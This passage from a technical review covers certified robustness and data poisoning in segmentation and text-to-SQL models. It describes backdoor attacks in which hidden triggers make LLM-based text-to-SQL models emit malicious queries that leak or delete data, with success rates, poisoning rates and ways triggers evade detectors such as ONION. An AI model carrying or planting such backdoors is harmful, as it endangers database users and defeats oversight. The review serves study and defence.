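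Massena and colleagues put the speed advantage at about 600 times, but much of it comes from SegCertify's software. Going from 80 to 120 network runs added only about a second, so the statistical tests must have taken most of the minute. With 80 copies, a pixel can have only 81 different vote counts, so a program could look up the result for each in a table. The Lipschitz network would still be much faster because it runs once instead of at least 80 times.

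The limits of the approach are clearer in a medical test, where the network marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. Against attacks of length 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that the network misses no more than 61% of the polyp pixels. The guarantee is weak partly because the bound assumes the attacker can produce any change of length Lε in the scores, although many of these changes don't correspond to any image. On photographs of pets, the gap between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under real attacks widened as the attacks grew longer.

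### Guarantees about sampled perturbations

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) certifies ordinary networks without constraining their layers or smoothing their outputs. It uses conformal inference, a statistical method that predicts the range of future observations from past ones.

The user first chooses a set of permitted perturbations and a probability distribution over it, for example darkening randomly chosen bright pixels by varying amounts. The method samples perturbed images and records the network's scores. It uses one part of the sample to build a region that encloses the scores, and the other part to measure how far scores fall outside this region. It then enlarges the region to cover all but the worst of 8,000 measurements. A pixel counts as robust if its class scores higher than every other class throughout the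 enlarged region.

The resulting guarantee is that, with 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn from the chosen distribution give scores inside the region. This is because, if more than one perturbation in 1,000 fell outside, the chance of finding at most one among 8,000 would be below 0.3%. Verification took 5.6 minutes per image for lung X-rays, 9.8 for retinal scans and 18.3 for street scenes from the CamVid dataset. On Cityscapes, a simpler version that covers only 99% of perturbations took 3.5 minutes.

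The guarantee doesn't cover an adversary, although Hashemi and colleagues call the perturbed images adversarial examples. An attacker searches for the most damaging perturbation, which may be far rarer than one in 1,000. The tests on linked pages and logic puzzles showed that random changes can be almost harmless even when deliberate changes of the same size do great damage. The method suits disturbances that aren't deliberate, such as sensor noise, if the chosen distribution resembles them.

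### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and even an image that an attacker has already altered can receive one. If the attacker changed the image enough that a pedestrian is labelled "road", that label may be stable around the altered image. A classifier that always gives the same answer would receive a certificate for every input.

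Their argument is correct, but if the attack was shorter than the certified radius, the certified label on the altered image is also the smoothed model's majority label on the clean one, because distance is the same in both directions. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker whose budget is known, but reply that the label may still be wrong. Tests on labelled images address that point by counting only pixels that are both certified and correct. SegCertify's 88% on the Cityscapes test images is therefore a lower bound on the majority vote's accuracy against every attack shorter than 0.17.

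A more damaging objection is that the budget is so small. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate for one measure of distance may cover very little when changes are measured in another. A full Cityscapes image has about 6.3 million colour values. A change of length 0.17, the certified radius, alters each value by less than a fiftieth of one brightness level if it is spread evenly over all of them. The attacks that PIR-AT partly withstood changed each value by up to eight levels. An attack that uses this limit everywhere has a length of about 79, more than 450 times the certified radius. SegCertify's guarantee therefore covers hardly any of the attacks in those tests, and it usually doesn't cover rotating or shifting the image either.

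Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where to search, and recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Knowing the certified radius makes attacks just outside it easier to find, but the guarantee within the radius still holds, even against an attacker who knows everything about the model.

They grant that a partial guarantee improves security, but they worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections. Publishing the budget in terms that a user can picture, such as brightness levels or deleted words, would reduce that risk. This is already easy for linked pages, because the collective certificates express the budget as a number of edits. For images, a radius of 0.17 means little to users until it is converted to brightness levels.

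## Poisoned training data: hidden triggers in segmentation and text-to-SQL models

A certificate bounds how much an altered input can change a trained model's output. An attacker who poisons the training data can instead build an error into the model itself. With a backdoor, the error appears only when the input contains a trigger.

A backdoor in an image classifier changes the single label that the model outputs. With a structured output, the attacker can instead corrupt one part and leave the rest correct. Suppose pedestrians fill 2% of the pixels in a set of street scenes, and a backdoored model labels all of them as road whenever the trigger is visible. Pixel accuracy on the triggered images falls by at most 2 percentage points, for example from 96% to 94%. The mIoU falls more, by about 76/19 = 4 points if the model has 19 classes and its IoU for pedestrians was 76%. Neither measure need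 change on images without the trigger, which are usually the only images a buyer can test.

Researchers therefore measure the attack's effect separately from the model's performance on clean images. The attack success rate is the share of the victim class's pixels to which the model gives the attacker's chosen label when the trigger is present. Clean mIoU is the mean intersection over union on unaltered images. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

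### From whole images to single classes

In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues first copied the standard attack on classifiers by giving every poisoned training image the same label map, taken from an unrelated road scene. When the trigger was present, the trained models reproduced this map on 97% to 99% of pixels, but anyone who looked at the output would see it was wrong.

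Their second attack relabeled people as "palm" and left all other labels correct. They poisoned nearly 20% of the training images in ADE20K and tested three networks. The attack succeeded on 78% to 83% of the pixels showing people, and clean mIoU was equal to that of an unpoisoned model or up to 0.9 points higher. In another version, the trigger was an ordinary kind of object that already appears in many scenes, so the attacker had to change only the labels and not the images. This version succeeded on 72% to 76% of pixels.

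ADE20K has 150 classes, so failing completely on one class lowers a model's mIoU by at most 0.7 points. A stable mIoU on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model still segments every class well.

### A trigger on one object that changes another

*Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (Lan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which a trigger on one object changes the labels of another. For example, a small printed pattern on a wall can make the model label all the cars in the scene as road. The attack works because the network uses each pixel's surroundings to classify it. Similarly, deleting a word on one web page can change the label of a linked page.

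In the basic attack, the pattern appears at a random place outside the cars. Lan and colleagues strengthened the attack in two ways. The first method places the pattern close to the cars in the poisoned training images. The second keeps the position random but also gives each of 50,000 random pixels in every poisoned image the label of another class in that image. They argue that this relabeling forces the network to use more of the scene when it classifies a pixel, so a distant trigger has more influence.

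The table shows success rates for a DeepLabV3 network on Cityscapes when the trigger is within 60 pixels of a car at test time. The last column gives clean mIoU for the version with random labels.

| Poisoning rate | Basic attack | Trigger near cars in training | Random labels added | Clean mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 73.6% |
| 1% | 27.7% | 54.9% | 66.9% | 73.1% |
| 5% | 62.1% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 73.3% |
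| 10% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 95.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 95.5% | 96.8% | 72.5% |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, only about 30 of the 2,975 training images are poisoned. When the trigger was 120 to 150 pixels from the nearest car, the attack's success rate at 5% poisoning fell from 82% to 46% for the model trained with nearby triggers, but only from 92% to 91% for the one trained with random labels. However, the random labels cover almost a tenth of each poisoned image, so anyone who inspects the label maps should notice them.

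Lan and colleagues also printed the pattern on a large sheet, filmed it outdoors and extracted 265 frames. The three versions succeeded on 60% to 64% of car pixels. The correct labels for these frames came from an unpoisoned model instead of human annotators, so the figures are approximate.

### Which errors an attacker can plant

Attacks can do more than erase an object. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of partial corruption in *Poisoning the Pixels*, using driving scenes from the BDD100K dataset. They first trained a substitute model to choose the trigger's appearance and to find pairs of classes that are easier to confuse because their internal features are similar. The table shows success rates for a ConvNeXt-T network.

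| Effect of the trigger | 5% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Cars become people | 89.4% | 93.5% |
| Cars become road | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| Road becomes cars | 93.5% | 98.4% |
| Pavement becomes road | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Only the car carrying the trigger becomes road | 85.3% | 90.8% |
| A car becomes road only if it carries the trigger and is red | 86.2% | 92.0% |

The last two are especially hard to find by testing, because other cars in the same image keep their correct labels.

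The attacks were sometimes less well hidden than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Three of the first four lowered PSPNet's clean mIoU from 58.9% to between 49% and 51%, a drop that a user who knew what accuracy to expect would notice. ConvNeXt-T's clean mIoU stayed within 0.6 points of the unpoisoned model's 63.2% in all four.

Rare classes were harder to attack. When the attacker tried to make the model label other objects as road, the success rate was 94% for cars, 75% for people, 41% for riders and 1% for trains. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result for trains to their rarity in the data, which leaves few examples to poison. So the classes that affect overall accuracy least are also, to some extent, the hardest to attack.

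Zhang and colleagues also adapted the method to a small version of SAM2. The trigger made the model distort an object's outline, erase it or draw one where there was no object, and each of these attacks succeeded about 91% of the time.

### Why defences for classifiers transfer poorly

Most defences against backdoors come from image classification, where the trigger changes the whole answer. Zhang and colleagues adapted six of them and found that none stopped the attacks reliably.

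A classifier often learns a trigger faster than it learns the real task, so poisoned examples have unusually low losses early in training. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) sets these low-loss examples aside and later trains the model to unlearn them. In segmentation, each image's loss combines all its pixels, most of which still have correct labels, and the losses of poisoned and clean images overlapped heavily. ABL only lowered the success rate of the attack that makes the model label cars as road from 94% to 78%, and it reduced clean mIoU from 63% to 59%.

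Three other methods look for triggers in the input of a trained model. STRIP changes the input repeatedly and measures how much the prediction varies, since a trigger tends to force the same answer. For segmentation, Zhang and colleagues combined the uncertainty of all pixels into one score for the image. If a trigger removed all uncertainty from 2% of the pixels, and those pixels had average uncertainty before, the image's mean uncertainty would fall by only 2%. STRIP detected at most 11% of triggered images.

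Beatrix flags images whose internal features are unusual for their class. A street scene has no single class, so Zhang and colleagues used whichever class covered the most pixels, typically road. Beatrix then detected at most 10% of triggered images. When they used the features of cars instead, it detected 55% of triggered images for the attack that turns pavement into road, but at most 20% for the other attacks. TeCo, which measures how predictions change when the image is blurred or otherwise degraded, detected at most 38% at its most sensitive setting. These adaptations were simple, and a detector that examined every region separately might do better. Still, the defences failed even though the attackers hadn't tailored their triggers to evade any of them.

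The remaining two methods change the trained model. Pruning, which removes internal channels that are rarely active on clean images, had almost no effect. Fine-tuning, which continues training on clean images, lowered the success rate of the attack that makes the model label cars as road from 94% to 53% when it used 10% of the clean data. Lan and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered the success rate of their basic attack from 93% to 8%, but that of the version with nearby triggers only to 55%. Testing only on the basic attack would therefore have overstated how well fine-tuning works.

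Another approach from classification tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a small pattern that makes the model output a given class. An unusually small pattern suggests a backdoor. Li and colleagues argued that this search takes too much computation for segmentation because it has to cover every pair of victim and target classes. There are 22,350 ordered pairs with 150 classes but only 342 with the 19 classes of Cityscapes, so computation alone doesn't rule out the search. Segment Cleanse, a version built for segmentation, works against some attacks but misses others completely.

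### Repairing only the affected pixels

*RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) presents a defence designed for partial corruption. Brosch and Maag found that a backdoor often changes the network's final class scores more than its internal features, so a pixel that the network labels as road may still have internal features typical of a car.

The attack can be described as moving probability from the victim class to the target class. Suppose a pixel has probabilities of 0.7 for car, 0.2 for road and 0.1 for everything else. If the trigger moves 0.4 from car to road, the probabilities become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the label changes from car to road. Any shift above (0.7 − 0.2)/2 = 0.25 is enough. Undoing the attack means moving the probability back, but the defender doesn't know the two classes, the affected pixels or the size of the shift.

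RePAIR estimates the classes from a collection of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger. For a convolutional network it averages the internal features of the pixels that the model assigns to each class. It then compares every pixel with these averages. If many pixels resemble cars internally but come out as road, "car to road" becomes the suspected attack. The collection presumably has to include some triggered images for this pattern to appear. (For transformers, the method combines evidence from several layers.)

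The next step discards images in which evidence of the victim class is badly damaged, so that the repair doesn't learn from poisoned examples. When the model is in use, RePAIR leaves its weights unchanged. It looks for pixels that show the suspected contradiction, moves their internal features towards those of the victim class, and runs the rest of the network again. If the wrong label remains, it adjusts the scores of the two classes directly.

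Brosch and Maag compared RePAIR with four other defences against eight attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%. One of the attacks, *ConSeg* (2025), uses the context of the scene instead of an artificial pattern. The table shows success rates for seven of the attacks on a DeepLabV3+ network trained on Cityscapes, and the clean mIoU averaged over all eight. It omits pruning, which again had almost no effect.

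| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Segment Cleanse | ABL | RePAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer, trigger near cars | 88.6% | 56.4% | 0.4% | 83.9% | 1.2% |
| Influencer, random labels | 97.4% | 12.4% | 0.9% | 94.6% | 1.0% |
| ConSeg | 86.2% | 84.5% | 86.2% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Cars become road | 95.5% | 13.4% | 3.3% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Cars become people | 97.0% | 81.9% | 94.2% | 90.4% | 1.0% |
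| Road becomes cars | 96.9% | 86.4% | 96.9% | 86.2% | 0.5% |
| Pavement becomes road | 96.8% | 97.7% | 37.0% | 92.2% | 7.9% |
| Average clean mIoU | 73.3% | 37.7% | 74.1% | 41.0% | 74.5% |

ConSeg's success rate did not change under Segment Cleanse, which suggests that the defense found no backdoor and left the model unchanged. Fine-tuning stopped some attacks but also halved clean mIoU, so much of its effect may come from damaging the model in general. RePAIR was the only method that worked against every attack. On a SegFormer network, it reduced every success rate to at most 0.5%, though clean mIoU fell from 75.8% to 72.3%. It was less effective on Pascal VOC, where 5% to 20% of the victim pixels still got the attacker's label.

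The unpoisoned DeepLabV3+ network had a clean mIoU of 78.7%, so the attacks had lowered clean mIoU by more than five points on average. This drop is much larger than Lan and colleagues reported, and a developer with a trustworthy copy of the training data could detect it by training a second model.

All eight attacks predate RePAIR, so they don't show how it would fare against someone who knows how it works. Brosch and Maag's own analysis shows where such an attacker would aim. If RePAIR has identified the right pair of classes and creates no new errors, then

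remaining success ≤ original success × [m + (1 − m) · f],

where m is the share of successfully attacked pixels that have lost the internal evidence of their true class, and f is the share of the located pixels that the repair fails to fix. If the original success rate is 95%, m is 2% and f is 1%, at most 2.8% of the victim pixels still get the attacker's label. If an attacker poisons the model so that m rises to 50%, the limit rises to 48%. RePAIR has additional tests for pixels with weak internal evidence, but this limit doesn't take them into account. Nor does the formula give a guarantee in advance, unlike provable defences against poisoning, because the defender can't measure m without knowing which pixels the attack has changed.

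### Backdoors in models that write database queries

A text-to-SQL model turns a question such as "Which patients are over 60?" into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The parts of a query must be consistent with one another and with the database, or the query won't run. A backdoored model can write most of the requested query correctly but change or add one part, making the database reveal extra records, stall or delete data.

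Partial corruption is hidden differently in text-to-SQL than in segmentation. Accuracy is usually measured as the share of queries that return the right result, so one harmful part can make the whole query count as wrong. Testing accuracy on triggered questions would therefore expose many attacks immediately, but the backdoor stays hidden because ordinary test questions don't contain the trigger.

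*On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022) describes a very simple backdoor attack, in which each malicious command has one complete sentence as its trigger. The attack always worked on four open-source language models and didn't affect their normal performance. However, a whole sentence is easy for a model to memorise, and an ordinary user is unlikely to type it by chance. *TrojanSQL* reports success rates of up to 99% on models fine-tuned for the task and up to 89% on systems that prompt a large language model.

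*Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ToxicSQL, an attack that uses short, inconspicuous triggers and requires the malicious query to run on a real database. In the main scenario, the attacker downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and uploads it again for others to use. The experiments used Spider, a collection with 7,000 training questions about many databases. The table shows results for T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter language model, with one trigger and one type of malicious query.

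| Poisoned share | Attack success | Accuracy on normal questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 61.5% |
| 0.44% | 79.4% | 56.3% |
| 2.20% | 80.6% | 57.6% |
| 4.47% | 81.2% | 61.6% |
| 6.66% | 76.4% | 60.9% |

The attack's success rate can be higher than the model's normal accuracy because a malicious query counts as a success if it runs and contains the harmful part, even if it doesn't answer the question correctly.

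Lin and colleagues emphasise that poisoning 0.44% of the data, or about 31 examples, is enough for the attack to work. But the model trained on that data also lost five points of normal accuracy, while the model trained with ten times as many poisoned examples lost none. The 31 examples are therefore unlikely to have caused the loss directly, and it may reflect differences between training runs. The attack still succeeded 61% of the time with 0.24% of the data poisoned (about 17 examples), but never with 0.11% (about eight).

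Attack success rates for T5-Base ranged from 52% to 86% across four triggers, four types of malicious query and two sets of test questions. Accuracy on questions without a trigger was at most 2.1 percentage points below the clean model's. The poisoning rate was 10% for one type of query and 4.47% for the others. The lowest success rate in the main tests was 39%, for a smaller model on unfamiliar databases. Models trained to recognise unsafe content were no safer; the eight-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 produced the malicious query in 80% of cases in one test after poisoned fine-tuning. All these models are small by current standards.

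### Checking the question, the model and the query

Filtering the training data can help an organisation that trains its own model, but not one that downloads a finished model. An attacker who publishes only the model can claim that the data was clean.

The user can instead look for triggers in incoming questions. ONION, a detector designed for text, flags words that make a sentence less natural. It flagged 0% to 80% of questions containing Lin and colleagues' new triggers, depending on the trigger, and 8% of ordinary questions. An attacker who knows a system uses ONION can test several triggers and keep one that it misses. The trigger that ONION never flagged still gave attack success rates of 52% to 83% on T5-Base.

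Lin and colleagues also had a language model rephrase 200 questions, then inserted the trigger into the rephrased versions. The attacks still worked, in one case 91% of the time, which shows that the backdoor doesn't depend on the wording of the question. A system might remove the trigger by rephrasing each question before passing it to the text-to-SQL model, but the experiment didn't test this defence.

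Fine-tuning on clean data helped even less than in segmentation. When Lin and colleagues used 80% of the training set for the attack and the remaining 20% for clean fine-tuning, one attack success rate rose from 75% to 77% and another fell from 80% to 78%. The clean data has no examples that pair the trigger with a correct query, so fine-tuning on it doesn't directly train the model to ignore the trigger.

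Checking the finished query is more promising in principle, because the harmful part has to appear there. Lin and colleagues ran two SQL checking tools and reviewed 189 rules from a third, and none caught any of the malicious queries. But this is a weak test of output filtering, because such tools mostly check syntax and style. In the published example, one tool reported only a missing line break. Lin and colleagues recommend flagging risky operations for review. This should catch their own attacks, but an attacker who knows which operations are flagged can look for a harmful query that avoids them.

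*VisPoison* (2024) extends these attacks to models that turn questions into charts. Its current version reports that both its own attack and ToxicSQL succeed almost every time on models the attacker can train. It also tests a defence based on instructions in the prompt, and finds ToxicSQL's artificial triggers easier to counter than *VisPoison*'s, which blend into the meaning of the question.

Database permissions can block harmful queries without anyone having to detect the trigger or recognise the query as malicious. If the model's account has read-only access, the database will refuse a command to delete a table, even if the attacker knows about the restriction. Preventing a query from revealing too much requires finer permissions, which restrict each user to particular tables or rows.

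## Learning with guarantees from corrupted training data

Database permissions limit the damage that a poisoned model can do, but they don't fix the model. A guarantee for the learner would limit how much a given amount of false data can change what it learns. In 2016, Torkamani knew of no published work that attempted to guarantee robustness to poisoning, and thought such work would be worthwhile, especially for tasks with few training examples.

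Guarantees did exist for simpler problems, such as estimating an average. *Outlier-Robust Learning of Ising Models Under Dobrushin's Condition* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) traces them to John Tukey and Peter Huber, who in the 1960s began designing estimators that tolerate a fixed share of false data. The time these estimators took grew exponentially with the number of variables. Two groups of computer scientists published the first efficient replacements in 2016, and others have since extended them to simple models of linked labels.

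### How much an adversary can hide

The Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, is one of the simplest Markov networks. Every label is +1 or −1, and a labelling x has probability

P(x) = exp(Σ θᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ) / Z.

The sum runs over pairs of nodes, θᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j (zero if there is none), and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model has no input, such as the words on a page, and describes only how the labels depend on each other. Each training sample is a complete labelling, for example the votes of a group of people on one question.

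In Huber's contamination model, each sample comes from the true distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from a distribution Q that the adversary chooses freely. The learner sees samples from

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

Suppose two labels have a link of weight 0.5, so they agree in 73% of clean samples. An adversary with ε = 10% adds only samples in which they disagree. The labels now agree in 66% of samples, and a learner that doesn't account for the corruption estimates a weight of 0.33. More data can't correct this, because a clean model with weight 0.33 would produce the same distribution of samples. If the true weight is 0.11, the same adversary can bring agreement down to 50% and hide the link completely.

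Prasad, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *On Learning Ising Models under Huber's Contamination Model*, worked out how large such errors can get. They assumed that the absolute weights of all the links at any one node add up to less than 1. Under this assumption, two Ising models whose probabilities for any event differ by at most ε must also have similar weights. The errors in the weights at one node, combined into a single length, are at most a constant times

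ε√log(1/ε),

however many nodes the network has. The contaminated distribution is within ε of the true one, and the closest Ising model to it is at least as close. That model is therefore within 2ε of the truth, and its weights are nearly right. No method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of ε.

The learner can even recover exactly which labels are linked if it knows a lower bound on the links' weights and ε is small enough compared with that bound. It keeps the links whose estimated weight exceeds half the bound. But Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a 2019 result that finding the links is impossible when an adversary corrupts even a tiny fraction of the samples. The two results are compatible because an adversary can always hide a sufficiently weak link. With ε = 1%, for example, it can hide a link of weight 0.01.

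With finite data, Prasad and colleagues treat each node separately. In an Ising model, the probability of one label given all the others has the form of a logistic regression. On clean data, the gradient of the log-likelihood averages zero at the true weights, so the learner looks for weights at which the average is close to zero in every direction. To keep false samples from distorting an average, it uses half of the data to find the shortest interval that contains most of the values, then averages only the values from the other half that fall inside it.

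This method needs few samples but has to search an exponential number of candidate weights and directions. The simulations, on graphs of 12 and 15 nodes, checked the theory by comparing pairs of known models. They didn't run the estimator on corrupted samples. Prasad and colleagues warn that in voting data the outliers may be an honest minority, whose influence a robust estimator would reduce.

### An efficient algorithm

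Diakonikolas and colleagues found the first efficient method. Their adversary is stronger because it can remove true samples as well as add false ones. In the two-label example, if the adversary changes 10% of all samples from agreement to disagreement, agreement falls from 73% to 63% and the apparent weight falls to 0.27.

Their algorithm depends on robust estimates of an average. Suppose the clean data have a variance of about 1 in every direction. If 1% of the samples are false and shift the average by 0.1, they must lie about 10 units away, which adds 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance in that direction. An algorithm can notice that the variance has doubled and discard the most extreme samples. It may miss smaller shifts, so the error is on the order of √ε. If it knows the correct variance to within τ, it can notice smaller excesses, and the error falls to about √(ετ) plus a term of order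 ε log(1/ε). The algorithm uses each estimate of the model to learn the variance more accurately:

1. It turns each sample into a list of products xᵢxⱼ, one for each pair of nodes. A product is 1 if the two labels agree and −1 if they don't.
2. It estimates the average of these products robustly, with an error of about √ε.
3. It finds the Ising model that has these averages. This is a convex problem, and each step of gradient descent compares the target averages with those of samples simulated from the current model.
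4. It simulates more samples from the fitted model, measures how the products vary together, and rescales the real data so that the variance is close to 1 in every direction.
5. It estimates the averages again, now with the smaller error, and returns to step 3.

About log log(1/ε) rounds are enough. The refinement reduces the error by a larger factor when less of the data is poisoned. Ignoring unknown constants, the error falls from 0.1 to 0.05 when ε is 1%, and from 0.01 to 0.0009 when ε is 0.01%.

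| | Prasad and colleagues | Diakonikolas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The adversary can | add samples | add and suppress samples |
| Error | ε√log(1/ε), for the weights at any one node | ε log(1/ε), for all the weights together |
| Computing time | exponential | polynomial |
| Samples for 100 nodes with four links each, ε = 1%, without constants | about a million | about 100 million |

Diakonikolas and colleagues' figures apply when no node favours either label by itself. If some nodes do, the guarantee requires weaker links and covers the probabilities of labellings but not the individual weights.

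Both methods require the link weights at each node to add up to less than 1. This limits the variance and makes the simulations fast, but it excludes many problems where structured prediction is most useful. If a pixel has four equally strong links, for example, each weight must be below 0.25, and two labels joined only by a link of weight 0.25 agree 62% of the time. The labels of neighbouring pixels in a photograph agree far more often. Without the assumption, Prasad and colleagues could guarantee only an error of about √ε or, for a network with k links, ε√k, whichever is smaller.

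The theory is also hard to apply to linked web pages, because they often form one large network, which counts as a single sample. A spammer corrupts some of the nodes in that network instead of a share of many networks. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) mentions several recent papers on networks with contaminated nodes and lists related kinds of contamination among its open problems. It also calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic", because no estimate can converge to the truth while ε stays constant.

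For labels with more than two values, Li, Shi and colleagues choose the links that do best against the worst distribution near the training data. One version measures the distance between two distributions by how many labels would have to change to turn one into the other. The permitted distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of samples, but if an attacker poisons a fixed share of the samples, the distance between the poisoned and clean distributions doesn't shrink. With enough data, the clean distribution therefore lies beyond the permitted distance, and the worst-case loss no longer bounds the loss on clean data. The approach suits scarce or slightly noisy data better than data that an attacker keeps poisoning.

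### Trees with randomly flipped labels

Katiyar, Shah and Caramanis (2020), in *Robust Estimation of Tree Structured Ising Models*, considered labels corrupted by faulty sensors instead of an adversary. Each label i flips independently with an unknown probability qᵢ below one half. The labels are linked in a tree, and the learner has to find the links.

In a tree, the correlation between two labels is the product of the correlations along the path between them. If +1 and −1 are equally common, the flips multiply the correlation between labels i and j by (1 − 2qᵢ)(1 − 2qⱼ). Suppose neighbours in a chain 1–2–3 have a correlation of 0.8, so the two ends have a correlation of 0.8² = 0.64. If only sensor 2 makes errors and it is wrong 10% of the time, all three observed correlations are 0.64, and we can't tell from them which label is in the middle. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the observed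 correlation between the ends (0.64) is higher than the correlation of either end with the middle (0.48). The standard Chow–Liu algorithm, which links the most strongly dependent pairs, then joins the ends directly.

With four labels, some information survives. Write ρᵢⱼ for the observed correlation between labels i and j. In a chain 1–2–3–4,

ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ / (ρ₁₄ρ₂₃) = 1, but ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ / (ρ₁₂ρ₃₄) < 1.

Each label appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so the effect of the flips cancels out. The ratios show that labels 1 and 2 are on one side of the chain and 3 and 4 on the other, but not which label of each pair is at the end. Katiyar and colleagues combine many such tests to recover the whole tree except for possible swaps between an end node and its neighbour, which they prove no method can resolve.

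For n labels, their algorithm takes time proportional to n³. The number of samples it needs grows only with log n, but the bound on that number has a large constant. For 15 balanced labels with neighbour correlations between 0.5 and 0.8 and flip rates up to 10%, the bound is about 10¹⁷ samples for a 95% chance of success. The algorithm needed far fewer in simulations of that size, so the bound is a poor guide to how much data to collect.

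The cancellation also requires the flips to be independent. If an adversary flipped labels 1 and 4 in the same samples, ρ₁₄ would change by a factor that appears nowhere else in the ratios, and the test could give the wrong answer.

### Why random noise is easier: labels on a grid

The difference between random and coordinated errors is easiest to see on a grid. *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction* (Globerson, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2014) studies a grid in which each node has a true label of +1 or −1, and the corrupted data are evidence about these labels. For each pair of neighbours, the learner receives a report on whether their labels match, which is wrong with probability p. It also receives a report on each node's label, which is wrong with probability q, possibly close to one half.

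Finding the labelling that best fits all of this evidence is NP-hard, so their algorithm works in two stages. The first stage ignores the node reports and finds the labelling that agrees with the most edge reports, which takes polynomial time on a grid. Reversing every sign in that labelling gives another that agrees with the same edge reports, so the second stage picks whichever of the two agrees with more node reports.

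For N nodes and p below 1/39, the expected number of wrong labels is at most a constant times p²N, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The square comes from a lemma. If the first stage mislabels a connected region, at least half of the edge reports around its boundary must be false, since otherwise flipping the region's labels would give a better fit. An isolated pixel inside the grid has four edges, so at least two of their reports must be false for it to be mislabeled. When p = 1%, the probability of this is about 0.0006. In a 500 by 500 image, such isolated errors would affect at most about 150 of the 250,000 pixels. Larger regions have longer boundaries and are much less likely to be wrong.

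Random noise at 1% corrupts about 5,000 of the image's 499,000 edge reports. An adversary could instead falsify only the 500 reports along a line down the middle. The labelling with one half reversed then agrees with every edge report. The final vote can't correct this because it can only reverse the whole image, so 125,000 pixels end up wrong. The adversary thus causes hundreds of times as many errors with a tenth as many false reports. Voting separately in each half could repair the damage if the node reports are informative enough, but the algorithm doesn't do this.

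Even when the noise is random, accuracy depends on the shape of the network. On a long chain, a single false edge report can reverse every label beyond it, so the number of errors grows in proportion to N however small p is. A grid has many paths between two nodes, so a false report on one path can be corrected using the others.

Later papers kept the random noise and changed other parts of the problem. *Inference in Sparse Graphs with Pairwise Measurements and Side Information* (2017) covers other sparse networks, and *Exact inference in structured prediction* (2019) studies when every label can be recovered. *Approximate Inference in Structured Instances with Noisy Categorical Observations* (2019) allows more than two labels, which makes each edge report less informative. *Partial Inference in Structured Prediction* (2023) uses the same noise model. None of these guarantees would hold against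 an adversary who can choose which reports to falsify.

### Letting separately trained models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) limits how many models a poisoned example can affect, and it works with any learner, including a deep network. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a majority vote. Each example's content alone determines its part, so adding or removing one example changes only one model, no matter how an attacker designs it.

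Suppose 35 of 50 models label an input "car" and 15 label it "road". A poisoned example can switch at most one vote from "car" to "road", which narrows the lead of 20 by two. After nine poisoned examples "car" still leads by 26 to 24, and after ten the vote is tied. The prediction therefore withstands nine poisoned examples, or ten if ties go to "car". If the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones, each may affect two votes, because the altered example can move to a different part of the training data.

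Unlike a randomised smoothing certificate, this guarantee involves no sampling error. It also covers backdoors, because the vote on an image with a trigger is the same as it would have been without the poison. But models trained on clean data might still misclassify such an image, since the guarantee doesn't protect against changes to the input.

However, each model gets little data. Cityscapes has 2,975 training images, so 50 models would have about 60 each. Even a unanimous vote would withstand at most 25 poisoned images, while the weakest backdoor attack tested on this dataset used about 30. More parts would raise the limit, but the models would have even less data and would probably agree less often.

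The certificate also assumes that one poisoned example is enough to control a model. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) criticises this assumption as overly pessimistic when attackers can only add examples and want to lower overall accuracy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) addresses the problem for attackers who change only labels by calculating how many changes each model withstands. If every model in the 35 to 15 vote needs at least three changed labels to switch its vote, the attacker must change at least 30 labels, instead of ten, to switch the ten votes needed for a tie.

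With robust models, dividing the data into a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than dividing it into many small ones. In some tests, dividing the data even hid robustness that a single model had. The exact calculation works only for sufficiently wide networks, and the paper leaves effective certificates for networks of ordinary width to future work.

### From one label to a whole output

An attacker has to poison one training set for all test inputs, just as an attacker at test time has to use one altered image for all its pixels. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) uses this to certify many predictions together. Suppose five models vote on three items, and each item has the correct label by three votes to two:

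| Item | Models that vote correctly |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 |
| C | 1, 4, 5 |

Changing one model's vote can overturn any one of the three results, so certifying each result separately guarantees none of them. But no model is on the winning side for all three items, so an attacker who controls one model can overturn at most two results, and at least one label stays correct.

The gain was modest in one experiment with ordinary bagging, which trains models on overlapping random samples of the data. At the smallest poisoning budget, the number of predictions an attacker might change fell from 770 to 652 out of 10,000. At the next budget, neither kind of certificate guaranteed anything.

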